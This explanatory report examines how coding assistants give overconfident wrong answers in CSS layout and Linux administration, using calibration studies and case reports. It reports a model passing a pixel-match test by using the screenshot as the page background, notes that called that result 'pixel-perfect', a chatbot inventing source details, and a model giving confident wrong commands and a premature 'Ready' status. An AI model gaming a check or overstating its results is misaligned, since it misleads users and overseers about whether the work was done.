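# Overconfident wrong answers from coding assistants: CSS layout and system administration

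## What an overconfident wrong answer is

A coding assistant is a language model that people use to write, explain or repair code and commands, in a chat window, editor or terminal. Sometimes it presents a fix as finished when the fix does not work. In a typical exchange, someone asks for help with a web page whose columns do not line up. The assistant returns a few changed lines and says the page is fixed. The user loads the page and reports a gap under the header. The assistant says the user is right, names a cause for the gap and offers another fix in the same tone.

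That exchange contains an error, a confident claim and a revision. The new lines do not produce the layout, but the reply called the page fixed, though nobody had looked at it. The assistant revised its answer only after pushback, meaning a message in which the user says the answer is wrong or asks whether the model is sure. These three things do not always occur together. An assistant can hedge and still be wrong, and it can abandon a correct answer when a user objects. An overconfident wrong answer is a wrong answer that the assistant presents with more certainty than the model's record on such tasks supports.

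The user's complaint told the assistant something that had been missing from the conversation, that there is a gap on the screen. The revision therefore doesn't show that the right answer was available all along and the assistant only needed a nudge. The next fix may fail too. A personal blog post, *I Fixed the Same Mobile Bug 7 Times* (2026), describes a one-day website redesign that took 15 sessions. Session after session ended with "that should be it", and the next began with the user reporting that the page still slid sideways on a phone. This is one unchecked account, but it describes the same pattern happening repeatedly.

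The tool in that story was Claude Code, a coding agent. Coding agents are coding assistants that run commands and edit files themselves over many steps. Anthropic's *Build responsive web layouts* distinguishes the company's chat interface, which takes a description and returns code, from Claude Code, which analyses a project's stylesheets and changes the files directly. *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as language models combined with tools for navigating a project, editing code, executing commands and iterating on test results. When an assistant in a chat without tools says "fixed", it can only be predicting that the code will work. An agent ends its work with a completion report, which states that the task is done, partly done or failed, and a user may reasonably assume that the agent checked the result. But if the agent edited a stylesheet and never opened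 a browser, its report is also a prediction.

### The two kinds of work

A web page reaches the browser as text. Part of that text, the HTML, holds the content and its structure, such as headings and lists. CSS is the language that tells the browser how to size, place and style those elements. A CSS rule selects elements and lists declarations for them, each giving a property a value, such as a width of 200 pixels. In a step called rendering, the browser treats every element as a rectangular box and computes where all the boxes go, based on the rules, the window size and the content. The same code can look right on a laptop and broken on a phone, and a box's position may depend on a declaration attached to another element far up the page. People who write CSS change a line, reload the page and look at the result, but a model that receives only the code has to predict how the page will look.

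System administration is the work of keeping computers running, which includes installing and updating software, starting services such as web servers, setting permissions, and connecting machines to a network. Much of it is done with typed commands, and the right command depends on the machine. Linux comes in many distributions, which bundle the Linux kernel with other software. They differ in their package manager, which installs software, and in their init system, the first program the operating system starts, which then starts and supervises services. Instructions for systemd, a widely used init system, do not work on Alpine Linux, which uses OpenRC. Windows differs even more, with a different command shell and different conventions for file paths. An assistant in a chat window has only the user's description of the machine, and the user may not think to mention the init system.

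### Loud and silent failure

Wrong commands often fail with a visible error. If the program does not exist on the machine, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) prints "command not found" and records a number. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, a command returns zero if it succeeds and a nonzero number if it fails, such as 127 if the shell could not find it or 126 if the shell found it but could not execute it. A person sees the message, and a script or an agent can test the number.

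When a CSS property is misspelt, the browser drops the declaration and draws the page without it. W3C's *CSS Syntax Module Level 3*, the draft standard for reading stylesheets, requires the browser to check each construct against the grammar and treat an invalid one "as if it wasn't there at all". This rule lets today's browsers skip properties that are added to the standard later and still show the rest of the page. A 2017 bug report at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reproduces a console message about an unknown property that ends "Declaration dropped", but the reporter had to open the developer console with CSS errors switched on to see it.

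Some failures are even harder to detect. The browser ignores a width set on a short label inside a line of text, because elements that flow with text are as wide as their content. The declaration is valid CSS, so the browser shows no message about dropping it.

Silent failure, where a wrong instruction produces no obvious error and the user may think it worked, also happens at the command line. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an agent that tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent went on to build a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of the failure came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

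The same thing can happen at the level of a whole task. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 real bug reports from Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, and 44% of the patches passed the projects' tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed, with no crash or empty patch to alert anyone. "Confident" in Mehta's title refers to this steady submitting. The word fairly describes how the runs look from outside, but Mehta did not measure confidence in any of the senses most research uses.

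### Three senses of confidence

The user first notices an answer's tone, such as "this fixes it" rather than "this may fix it". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures tone by having a second model rate each reply from 0, for hesitant language, to 1, for language that leaves no room for doubt. "Almost certain" ranks above "very good chance". Tone can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of the GPT-4o answers that contained strong expressions of certainty were wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and those were general exam questions, not coding tasks.

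Stated confidence is a probability of being right that the model gives in words or numbers, usually only when asked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) shows the model a Python problem, tells it not to solve the problem yet, warns that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences, and asks for its confidence as a percentage. Other experiments ask for the model's confidence after it has answered. In both cases the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates its answers, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the percentage may reflect a learned style of communication.

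The remaining sense concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers take the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and, for longer texts, often average them. A high average means that the text is a typical continuation of what came before, but a typical stylesheet can still be wrong for a particular page. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average for the model CodeLlama was 0.962 on programs that passed their tests and 0.956 on programs that failed. The least certain tenth of the tokens distinguished the two groups somewhat better, at 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones. Ordinary users rarely see these numbers, and *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty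 in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that some closed models block access to them.

The senses of confidence differ enough that the distinction matters. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence score that 30 openly available models reported with the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. On individual questions the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The tasks tested language and knowledge, not programming. It is unsettled which of the two is the better guide to correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement.

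### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence in each and six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it had stated 60% confidence in each, it would have been well calibrated on those ten answers, but the same number would have been wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives a strict definition for code models, which requires the match to hold at every level of confidence. The same definition applies when token probabilities are used instead of stated confidence.

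A single failure therefore cannot establish overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and its wrong answers sound as sure as its right ones. Establishing overconfidence requires comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many answers on the relevant kind of task, since a model could be well calibrated over programming as a whole and badly overconfident about one init system.

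Poorly calibrated numbers can still be useful. If the model had given 95% to the six right answers and 85% to the four wrong ones, it would be about as overconfident as before. But anyone who had learned to distrust its 85% answers could pick out every error.

### What "outside the training pattern" can mean

A common explanation for these failures is that the task lay outside the pattern of the model's training data, but outsiders cannot check this for most models. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) set out to test 18 models on code they had not trained on. Only LLaMA's documentation gave enough detail about licences to build such a sample. StarCoder 2's documented filter happened to exclude the same code, but whether the remaining models had trained on it was unknown. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) concludes that any claim that a task falls outside the pattern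 of a closed model's training data has to rest on public proxies. In practice, then, a task counts as unfamiliar when a proxy suggests that it is unlike most of the training data.

The usual proxy is how rare a programming language is. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted public GitHub projects in July 2025 and found 21.5 million for Python, 22,200 for Racket and 400 for MoonBit, whose compiler came out in December 2024. Four models of the GPT-4o generation solved 59% to 89% of a set of hard problems in Python and Java, but 0 to 1% in MoonBit and Gleam, another new language. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses published popularity rankings instead of project counts.

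Rarity is a rough measure. Sharma and Chopra count the topic labels that owners attach to their projects and get 684,596 for Python, about a thirtieth of the other figure. Their rare languages are also deliberately awkward (in one, a program is written as a play), so a low score reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

For operating systems, the nearest proxy is a platform's share. Jin and colleagues observe that most benchmarks and tools for coding agents focus on Linux. This is evidence about the benchmarks and tools around the models more than about their training data, though the two are probably correlated.

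Another proxy is whether a language or library appeared after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. If it did, it should not be in the model's training data. Where a developer publishes no cutoff, *NovelAPIBench* (2026) uses the model's release date. But a library's being older than the cutoff does not guarantee that the model knows it well. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on functions from three Python libraries, version by version. Accuracy on functions that had changed over time fell towards the newest versions, and closeness to the cutoff did not explain the fall. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed functions than on stable ones. Many of the outdated calls still run, so nothing prompts the model to look anything up.

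These proxies work fairly well for system administration, where one can count how often an init system is used. They work badly for CSS, which is three decades old and present on most web pages, so judged by rarity it should be among the most familiar languages. If a layout task is unfamiliar, that is presumably because of its particular combination of page, content and window, and nobody has counted how often those combinations occur.

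### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports show that a failure happens and how it unfolds. *Lies Damn Lies and the Box Model Part 1* (2026), the software company Pydantic's account of tracking down a stray scrollbar with Claude, reports that the last suggested fix would have hidden the scrollbar and left an unexplained rule in the code, a detail no benchmark score would include. Case reports cannot show how common such failures are, because people write up the memorable ones.

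Measuring how often coding assistants make errors requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed test of success. *OS-Bench* asked agents to make software written for one operating system work on another without breaking the original. In October 2026, the best combinations of model and tools succeeded on 26.4% of the tasks aimed at Linux and 20.4% of those aimed at Windows. These scores measure how often the agents failed, but not what they told users about those failures.

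Confidence experiments test whether a model could have warned the user. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. The actual success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and all the agents' estimates were too high. Even if the estimates had been accurate, the experiment would not have shown whether agents volunteer them in ordinary sessions, where nobody asks.

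User studies test whether people notice wrong answers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained silent defects, then rated how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked it. They were about equally confident whether they had caught the defect or missed it. Their thoroughness ratings were a better sign of whether they had caught it. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it, on a five-point scale.

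## Case reports from CSS layout

### A second scrollbar

Pydantic was moving Logfire, its monitoring product, to a redesigned sidebar when Laura Summers, its lead design engineer, saw an extra scrollbar on the page for creating a new API key. The form correctly scrolled inside its own panel, but the whole page also had an outer scrollbar, which none of the other settings pages had. Summers published her account on 1 April 2026 and does not name the version of Claude.

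Summers worked on the bug with Claude Code, and each had information the other lacked. Summers could see the page and change it in the browser, while Claude could search the project's code and trace which component sat inside which. Describing the problem in words didn't help, so Summers took a screenshot of a working page, drew a red arrow to where the scrollbar belonged, and gave Claude the picture, but Claude then looked in the wrong place.

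They checked the boxes that enclose the form, from the outermost inwards, and every one had the right height. Then they measured the page itself. A browser can report an element's clientHeight, which is the height of the visible part, and its scrollHeight, which also includes content that doesn't fit. For the body element, which holds everything on the page, both were 584 pixels. For the html element, which encloses the body, clientHeight was 584 and scrollHeight was 1440, so something 856 pixels below the bottom of the window was counting as part of the page.

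Several guesses failed. A rule gave the sidebar's wrapper a minimum height, but the wrapper's actual height was correct. The number 1440 also appeared in the code as a maximum width, but this was a coincidence, since changing the width didn't change the scrollHeight. Pop-up notifications and similar elements sometimes sit outside the main layout, but deleting them all from the page didn't remove the scrollbar. Summers doesn't say which of these guesses came from Claude.

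Claude did suggest listing every element whose box extended below the window, and this list revealed the cause. Most of the entries were harmless, because table rows and fields further down the form are supposed to be there. Two entries, a checkbox and an invisible input beside it, ended at exactly 1440 pixels. The form's checkboxes came from Radix, a library of ready-made interface parts, which draws its own checkbox and adds a hidden input so that the browser submits the form properly.

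### The containing block

A browser normally places boxes one after another, each inside its parent. The declaration "position: absolute" takes a box out of that sequence and positions it relative to its containing block. That block is set by the nearest ancestor whose own position is relative, absolute, fixed or sticky. (A few other properties, such as transform, also qualify an ancestor.) If there is no such ancestor, the browser uses the initial containing block, a rectangle the size of the window at the top of the page.

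The declaration "overflow: hidden" makes the browser cut off whatever sticks out of a box. The bug came from an exception for absolutely positioned elements. The browser clips such an element only if its containing block is that box or something inside it, so an element can be nested in the box in the HTML and still not be clipped.

Radix's hidden input was absolutely positioned, so the browser looked for its nearest positioned ancestor. The main content area, the container with hidden overflow, the sidebar's wrapper and the body were all unpositioned. The browser therefore placed the input relative to the initial containing block, which is outside the container that should have clipped it. The input stayed beside its checkbox, 1440 pixels down, and the browser extended the page's scrollable height to reach it and added a scrollbar. Every page with a Radix checkbox had such inputs, but most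 pages were short enough for the inputs to fall within the window. This form had dozens of checkboxes in two tables.

The fix was to add the class "relative" to the container, which sets its position to relative. With no offsets specified, the container stays where it was but becomes a containing block. The browser's outward search stops there, so "overflow: hidden" cuts off the input along with everything else that sticks out.

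Claude's last proposal had been to put "overflow: hidden" on the html element, which would also have removed the scrollbar. But the browser would still have placed the input relative to the wrong block, and the new rule would have blocked scrolling on any page that really was taller than the window. Summers refused to patch the page before understanding it, and they found the cause within another ten minutes. Both deserve some credit, since Claude suggested the scan and Summers decided to keep looking. Summers admits to having forgotten the rule about containing blocks, or never fully learning it, and doesn't say which of them made the connection.

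This objection was unusual because it contained no new fact about the page, unlike a user's complaint about a gap under the header. The objection was to where Claude was ready to stop. A user who judged the proposal by looking at the page would have had no reason to object, since the symptom would have disappeared. It is hard to say whether Claude was overconfident about the proposal, because Summers doesn't quote the message.

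The same post has a better example of overconfidence. Summers showed Claude two versions of a design for a conference booth, both with a sample of coloured program code, and asked how the colours differed. Claude described bright teal-green text as "pink/magenta". When Summers objected, Claude immediately conceded that it "may have hallucinated a typical VS Code-style color scheme" (VS Code is a code editor) and advised Summers to trust human eyes over its own.

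Claude was right to back down, but this is weak evidence that it looked at the images again. It had the same images before and after the objection, and its explanation of the error may be another plausible guess. A model that yields to every objection would have written much the same thing even if the text really had been pink. One would have to object to some correct descriptions as well to tell whether Claude had looked again or simply yielded.

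Summers blames much of the trouble on the lack of a repeatable check. A programmer who writes a function to fetch a field from a database can also write a test for it, and a model can run the test. Judging a page requires remembering how it looked before the change and knowing how it should look afterward. That is a fair description of the sidebar work, but some layout tasks come with a reference picture that a program can compare with the page.

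### Two attempts at the Space Jam page

The website for the 1996 film *Space Jam* is still a favourite example of early web design. Its landing page has a ring of planets, each a link, on a background of stars. In December 2025 Jonah Glover published *I failed to recreate the 1996 Space Jam website with Claude*, about trying to get Claude to rebuild the page from a screenshot. Glover used Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, according to tilework-tech's *Space Jam 1996 Website Recreation*, the notes to a later attempt.

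In the discussion on the forum Hacker News, Glover said Claude had screenshots, a way to take its own, and Playwright, a program that lets software control a browser. Claude still put the planets in the wrong places. Glover thought this was because neither Claude nor the image-processing libraries could reliably tell what was a planet and what wasn't, so Claude had no dependable coordinates to work from. Glover guessed that Claude could get about 80% of the way but not the rest. One reader summed up the post as being about Claude's overconfidence that it could produce an exact copy.

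Access to the rendered page did not solve the problem, which suggests that models don't get layout wrong only because they never see the result. Another reader tried to set up a loop in which Claude inspected and improved its own interface components, but reported that it made no progress. Another found Claude poor at the details of layout, but within minutes got a C program from it that loads colour profiles on Linux. The program compiled on the first try and needed one correction.

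Glover also made a mistake, describing the original in the post as a page with "absolute positioning for every element". Readers who had built websites in the 1990s pointed out that the page was an HTML table with the planets in its cells, and that absolute positioning only arrived with the second version of CSS in 1998. Glover struck the sentence through and credited the correction. The mistake matters little to the test, which was about matching a picture, but it shows that a person can also be confidently wrong about how a familiar page is built.

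Glover also conceded that the exercise was contrived, since anyone who can load the page can download its code. A reader disagreed, pointing out that graphic designers routinely draw a page in a program such as Photoshop and give the picture to someone else to code, and Glover accepted the point.

A day after Glover's post, a writer using the name theahura replied with "I successfully recreated the 1996 Space Jam website with Claude". Theahura used the newer Opus 4.5 with Nori, their own set of configuration files for coding agents, which included instructions to write tests first and check the work in a browser. In a prompt of 75 words, by their own count, theahura supplied the screenshot and the original image files and demanded a "pixel perfect" match. Claude asked whether the page should adapt to different windows, and theahura told it to match the exact dimensions of the screenshot.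 Claude then wrote a test that compared its page with the screenshot pixel by pixel, a method theahura had not suggested. The conversation used about 35 million tokens.

In the version that passed, Claude used the screenshot as the page's background and put links over it instead of laying out the page. A reader on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, quoted the stylesheet line that loads "screenshot.png". Another found that the links were invisible and did not line up with the planets in the picture.

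According to the notes from tilework-tech, compression had slightly altered the stars in the screenshot, so Claude could match it exactly by using the screenshot itself but not by repeating the original star image across the page. The notes also record that Claude considered whether this was cheating before it went ahead, and they conclude that an optimizer pursues the objective it is given, whatever the person had in mind. That seems right, and it also limits how much a reference picture can help with the problem Summers described. The comparison was repeatable and Claude could run it unaided, but it tested only how one page looked in one window, and people usually want the layout as well.

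Claude made a second version, which does place the original image files separately over a repeated tile of stars. One reader judged it as close as the original files allow, apart from some red text. Another said that the image of the remaining differences showed the planets out of place too, which compression of the stars would not explain. *Recreating the 1996 Space Jam Website Using Claude AI* quotes an edit by theahura that switched the public page from the "cheating" version to the tiled one after complaints. The tiled version is the better evidence of what Opus 4.5 could do, and it supports a more modest claim than "pixel perfect".

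Even so, the notes open by calling the result "pixel-perfect" and mention the screenshot only further down. theahura admits that an AI wrote them, and much like an agent's completion report, they give the success before the qualification. Glover was briefly fooled, congratulating theahura and promising to link to the reply, but took this back when a reader pointed out the background, explaining, "I read it a bit too quickly this morning". Glover was probably as well prepared as anyone to notice the screenshot, but it made the page look right.

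It is also unclear why the second attempt went better. The notes attribute the improvement to configuration, but the model had also changed. One reader tried Opus 4.5 without any added skills and reported that it was taking browser screenshots within minutes. After strong hints to use basic image processing, it placed the pictures quickly but then failed badly on the footer. This suggests that the newer model accounts for some of the improvement. Separating the two causes would have required running each model several times with Nori and several times without it.

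### Chatbots asked about code they could not see

In February 2026 John Morgan and Philip Greenspun set out to compare chatbots on redesigning existing web pages, but did not get past a preliminary question. *Why Johnny LLM can't read web page source code* describes how they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the addresses of four pages on Greenspun's site and asked whether the pages all used the same CSS file. They do, and each page names the file in its head section, a part of the HTML that holds information for the browser and mostly doesn't appear on screen.

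This question tests code reading rather than layout skill. But a model that can't identify which stylesheet a page uses can't determine which rules apply to it, so any fix it suggests is a guess.

ChatGPT answered that the text it had retrieved began after the head section, so it could not see any stylesheet links. It then offered to fetch the full head section of each page. When Morgan and Greenspun accepted, it replied that its tool returned only the body of a page. Its first answer was properly cautious, but it then promised something its tool could not do. Claude warned that its tool might omit the head section and declined to confirm either way. When asked again, it reported no stylesheet links "in the content that was extracted", which is accurate but easy to misread as a statement about the pages themselves.

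Gemini answered no, described its findings as "based on the source code for each page", and quoted a stylesheet link from one page's head section. In the summary, it wrote that three of the four pages used no external CSS, but its list gave a CSS file for two. Every entry in the list is wrong when checked against the pages' actual code.

| Page | CSS files the page uses | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
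| Index of a book | margins-and-ads.css | none |
| Chapter of the book | margins-and-ads.css, philg.css | none |
| Photography index | margins-and-ads.css | philg.css |
| Tutorial on photographing interiors | margins-and-ads.css | philg.css |

Morgan and Greenspun conclude that all the models failed. They print no reply from Grok, and the other three failed in different ways. None of the three answered the question, but the replies from ChatGPT and Claude included a warning that the model had not seen the relevant code, so a user who read it would know to look the code up or paste it in. Gemini's reply had no such warning and was the only one of the three main answers that was overconfident in this report's sense. Its file names and quoted code also made it look the best researched.

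The reason for the missing head sections is less certain. ChatGPT's explanation was that its retrieval tools strip out such material because it isn't useful for summarizing text. Morgan and Greenspun sensibly treat that as unconfirmed, since a model's description of its own tools can be wrong. Several readers objected that the pair should have used a coding agent, which can download a page's raw code with an ordinary command. That would probably have settled the question in seconds, but it would not have helped people who put such questions to a chatbot. Morgan and Greenspun then downloaded the files and uploaded them to the chatbots by hand.

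### The sessions nobody wrote up

These accounts don't show how often Claude fails at layout, because nobody in them counted the requests it got right. Summers calls Claude's trouble with visual work a pattern, and that may well be so, but Summers would have had little to write about if Claude had found the missing "relative" in its first minute. Glover's failure drew more than 400 comments, and theahura, who had a tool to show off, wrote to refute it.

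Summers could not say whether working with Claude had been faster than working alone or with a colleague, because there was no second session to compare it with.

Readers of theahura's post ran into the same difficulty when they argued over whether Claude had managed the page in "one shot". One said that someone who throws four basketballs and sinks the last has taken four shots, and that the successful prompt had benefited from the earlier failures. Another replied that misses by inexperienced friends are not evidence of a good player's aim. They disagreed about which attempts to count, and neither post included a count of attempts.

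## Case reports from system administration

A model that can read a Linux machine's logs and query its hardware can still go badly wrong, even in a demonstration chosen by the people who built the tools. It should be better placed than a model guessing at a web page's layout, because most of what an administrator needs to know about the machine is available as text, whereas a layout fix has to be judged by eye.

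### A laptop that kept losing its Wi-Fi

*Talk to your Fedora system with the linux-mcp-server!*, a Fedora Magazine article written in late 2025 by Máirín Duffy and Brian Smith, introduces a tool from Red Hat, the company that sponsors the Linux distribution Fedora. The tool lets a language model read a machine's logs, hardware details and service status through MCP, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools. It was read-only, so the user had to carry out any repair.

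Duffy's ThinkPad kept dropping its Wi-Fi connection in the office, which had recently upgraded its network. She described the problem to gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, through Goose, an open-source agent application. The model called a series of tools and found that the Wi-Fi driver, ath12k, was logging "failed to enqueue rx buf: -28" every few minutes. It replied with a summary of the problem, six likely causes, a diagnostic checklist and a five-step "Quick-Fix Path".

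| What the model claimed | Verdict | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The driver keeps logging "failed to enqueue rx buf: -28" | Right | `journalctl -k -g ath12k` |
| This error makes the connection drop | Probably wrong | Compare the times of the log lines with the times of the drops |
| -28 is ENOMEM, out of memory | Wrong: 28 is ENOSPC, no space; ENOMEM is 12 | `errno 28`, or a table of Linux error numbers |
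| Use apt to update the firmware and a linux-image package | Wrong: Fedora uses dnf, and its package is called kernel | `cat /etc/os-release` |
| Set `ath12k_pci_disable_fast_rx` or `ath12k_pci_disable_ps` | No sign that either parameter exists | `modinfo -p ath12k` |
| Kernels 5.4 and 5.15 have a long-running fault in ath12k | Wrong: the driver first appeared in 6.3 | Release notes for Linux 6.3 |

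Chromium's *Linux Error Number Table (errno)* lists error 28 as ENOSPC, or "no space". Debian's *errno(3)* notes that the numbers can differ between processor architectures, but Chromium's table is correct for this laptop's x86 chip. In Qualcomm's source code for the driver, the function behind this message returns ENOSPC when a ring of buffers has no free slot, so "no space" doesn't refer to the disk. A failed memory allocation returns ENOMEM before the driver reaches the line that prints the message. The model's advice to close programs or add swap space was therefore meant for a memory shortage, but the logged error was for a full buffer ring.

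A reader, serafean, searched the source of kernel 6.17.11 for the two parameters and found neither. A web search led only back to the article. The model also told Duffy to move to kernel 5.18 or later if she was still on 5.15, but Phoronix's *Linux 6.3 Adds ath12k Driver For Qualcomm WiFi 7 Hardware Support* and Kalle Valo's summary of the patches for 6.3 both describe the driver as new in that release. A later demonstration in the article, apparently on the same laptop, shows kernel 6.17.7. The model called the card 802.11ax, which was wrong or at least out of date, since Linux Wireless' *About ath12k* describes a driver for the next generation, 802.11be.

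The diagnosis drew no objection. Duffy called it "the actual problem I was hoping it could find", and OSnews, which was scathing about the proposed fixes, agreed that the model had identified the problem. But about three months before the demonstration, Baochen Qiang, a Qualcomm developer, had posted a patch for the same message, *wifi: ath12k: downgrade log level for CE buffer enqueue failure* (2025). The patch attributes the message to timing. The Wi-Fi hardware passes events to the computer in a ring of buffers. After filling a buffer, it should advance a pointer and then interrupt the driver, which puts a fresh buffer in the ring. Sometimes the pointer moves late, so the driver finds no free slot, stops adding buffers for the moment and logs -28. It keeps count of the missing buffers and adds them once the pointer has moved.

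Qiang concluded that the failure causes no functional problem and turned the warning into a debugging message "to avoid misleading". The maintainer accepted the change, according to the thread under Qiang's cover letter. In 2024, James Prestwood had already reported the same line from the sister driver ath11k, in a message quoted in Qiang's reply. He saw it every few minutes but had noticed no bad behaviour. None of this rules out a different fault on Duffy's laptop, and Qiang had compiled the patch but not tested it. But the model gave no evidence that the log lines appeared when the connections dropped, and its diagnosis was probably based on a real but unrelated message.

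The model's hedging was a poor guide to which claims to doubt. Its six causes were labeled "likely", but its claim that the error "triggers a drop of the wireless link" had no qualifier.

Missing information about the machine is also unlikely to explain the apt commands. The first tool in the article's list of calls is Get System Information. It retrieves the operating system's name and version and the kernel version, according to *System Info Tools*, documentation from RHEL Lightspeed, the Red Hat project that develops the server. The documentation is slightly newer than the demonstration, and the article doesn't print what the tool returned, but the model's context very likely included the word "Fedora" when it recommended apt. In the article's last demonstration, where Duffy's prompt named Fedora repeatedly and listed several dnf commands, the model used dnf almost throughout. Perhaps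 a distribution's name has less influence in tool output than in the request, though two different tasks can't establish that.

### Would the user notice?

The first reader to object to apt called the answer embarrassing. Duffy replied that the results were otherwise impressive and that a user could tell the model that apt isn't a Fedora tool. She added that someone who didn't know this would "find out pretty quickly after trying it", and could then ask the model whether it was sure or have it review its answer.

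Other readers thought this assumed that users already had the knowledge they were asking for. One, jmiven, pointed out that beginners don't always know which package manager Fedora uses, and that a person who needs help with a problem probably can't debug the model's answer either. Another, cholling, described a user who corrects one mistake after another until the model gives an answer the user doesn't know to be wrong. That answer may be right, or it may contain errors the user doesn't know enough to spot.

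Both sides can find support in the model's five-step repair plan. The first two steps use apt, so on an ordinary Fedora machine the shell would print "command not found" and nothing would change, just as Duffy said. The user could paste that message back and would probably get a dnf command.

The third step writes a line into a configuration file that is meant to make the driver load with `ath12k_pci_disable_fast_rx` switched on. The command succeeds because it doesn't check the text it writes. When the laptop restarts, the program that loads drivers skips the line because it doesn't start with the keyword `options`. If it had, the kernel would have ignored the unknown parameter and loaded the driver anyway. Either way, a warning may appear in the system log, but the laptop starts normally and the user has no error message to paste back to the assistant.

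The fourth step, and the model's main check, is to restart and see whether the -28 message has gone. The user wants to know whether the connection still drops, and this check doesn't show that. On a kernel that includes Qiang's patch, the message disappears from the normal log whether or not the Wi-Fi works, so the user could easily credit whichever fix they tried last. Elsewhere the model suggested reading the parameter back from a system file, which would have exposed the mistake because the file wouldn't exist. Duffy promised to report in the comments whether the solution had worked, but the comments closed without a report.

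A reader called Four asked what would happen if a wrong command damaged the system instead of failing. Duffy answered that the server was read-only and gave the model only vetted commands. That limits what the model can do directly, but it doesn't protect a user who copies the model's suggestions into a terminal.

The article's second demonstration contains a command of that kind. Asked how to free disk space, the model recommended `podman system prune -a`, which removes unused containers (packaged programs that run in isolation) and the images they are made from. In its safety checklist, the model described the command as deleting things that no running or stopped container refers to, but the command deletes the stopped containers themselves, along with any data stored inside them. Podman warns about this and asks for confirmation, and the model advised checking the list of containers first,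 so a careful user has two chances to notice. Someone who trusts the checklist and types "y" will see no error, because the command has worked as designed, and may have no other copy of the data.

In the last demonstration, the model assessed whether the machine was ready for an upgrade from Fedora 42 to 43. It marked package health as "Ready", with no broken packages. A few lines later it prompted Duffy to run `dnf check`, the command that looks for broken packages, and to share the output. A reader could easily take "Ready" as a test result.

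After a reader named Beth objected to unmarked errors in commands that run with administrator rights, Duffy labelled the model's output more clearly and added a warning to review it before use. Beth was partly worried about sudo, the program that grants those rights. Once a user has entered the password, sudo doesn't ask for it again for a while, so a beginner's next mistaken command may run without a password prompt.

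Duffy also wrote that larger hosted models such as Claude and Gemini had given her better results. She used a small local model because system logs are sensitive and she didn't want to send them to a cloud provider. Her case is therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of 2025, let alone those of December 2026. Nobody in the discussion posted a larger model's answer to the same prompt, so we don't know how much better it would have done. But people who avoid cloud providers for the same reason will get answers from models more like the one she used.

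### One task, four init systems

A mix-up between init systems can be harder to spot than one between package managers, because part of a wrong answer may succeed. Suppose someone has installed the web server nginx and wants it to start now and at every boot. The commands, which require administrator rights, are as follows.

| Init system | Start nginx now | Start nginx at every boot |
|---|---|---|
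| systemd (Fedora, Debian) | `systemctl start nginx` | `systemctl enable nginx` |
| OpenRC (Alpine) | `rc-service nginx start` | `rc-update add nginx default` |
| runit (Void Linux) | `ln -s /etc/sv/nginx /var/service/` | The same command |
| rc (FreeBSD) | `service nginx start` | `sysrc nginx_enable=YES` |

Starting a service and enabling it are separate operations in most of these systems. Under systemd, enabling a service usually creates a link in a directory of services to start at boot, and `systemctl enable --now nginx` both enables and starts the service. OpenRC groups services into runlevels, and a machine normally boots into the one named "default". Runit watches a directory and starts any service linked there within a few seconds, so creating the link both enables and starts the service. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system that isn't a Linux distribution, keeps its boot settings in a file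 that `sysrc` edits. On FreeBSD, the service should be enabled first, because `service nginx start` won't start a service that isn't enabled.

An assistant that gives only the first half of the answer for Alpine will appear to have solved the problem. The website comes up and the user closes the chat, but nginx stays down after the next reboot, which may be weeks later.

On Alpine, systemd's commands fail immediately with "command not found". Results vary more in containers, because most run a single program and no init system. A container without `systemctl` gives the same error as Alpine. If `systemctl` is installed but systemd isn't running, `systemctl start nginx` fails with a message that the system wasn't booted with systemd. But `systemctl enable nginx` can still create its link, report that it did so and return zero, even though nothing in the container will act on the link. An agent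 that checked only the exit status would record the step as done.

A user or an agent can find out which commands apply by identifying process 1, the first process that the system started. On Linux, `cat /proc/1/comm` prints its name. If the name is "systemd" or "runit", that is enough to identify the service manager. On Alpine the command prints only "init", because the first process is a small program that calls OpenRC, so the user or agent needs a second check, such as whether `rc-service` exists. In a container, process 1 is often the application itself, such as "nginx", and whatever launched the container has to handle restarts. On FreeBSD, `ps -p 1 -o comm=` also prints "init", but `uname` gives the system's name.

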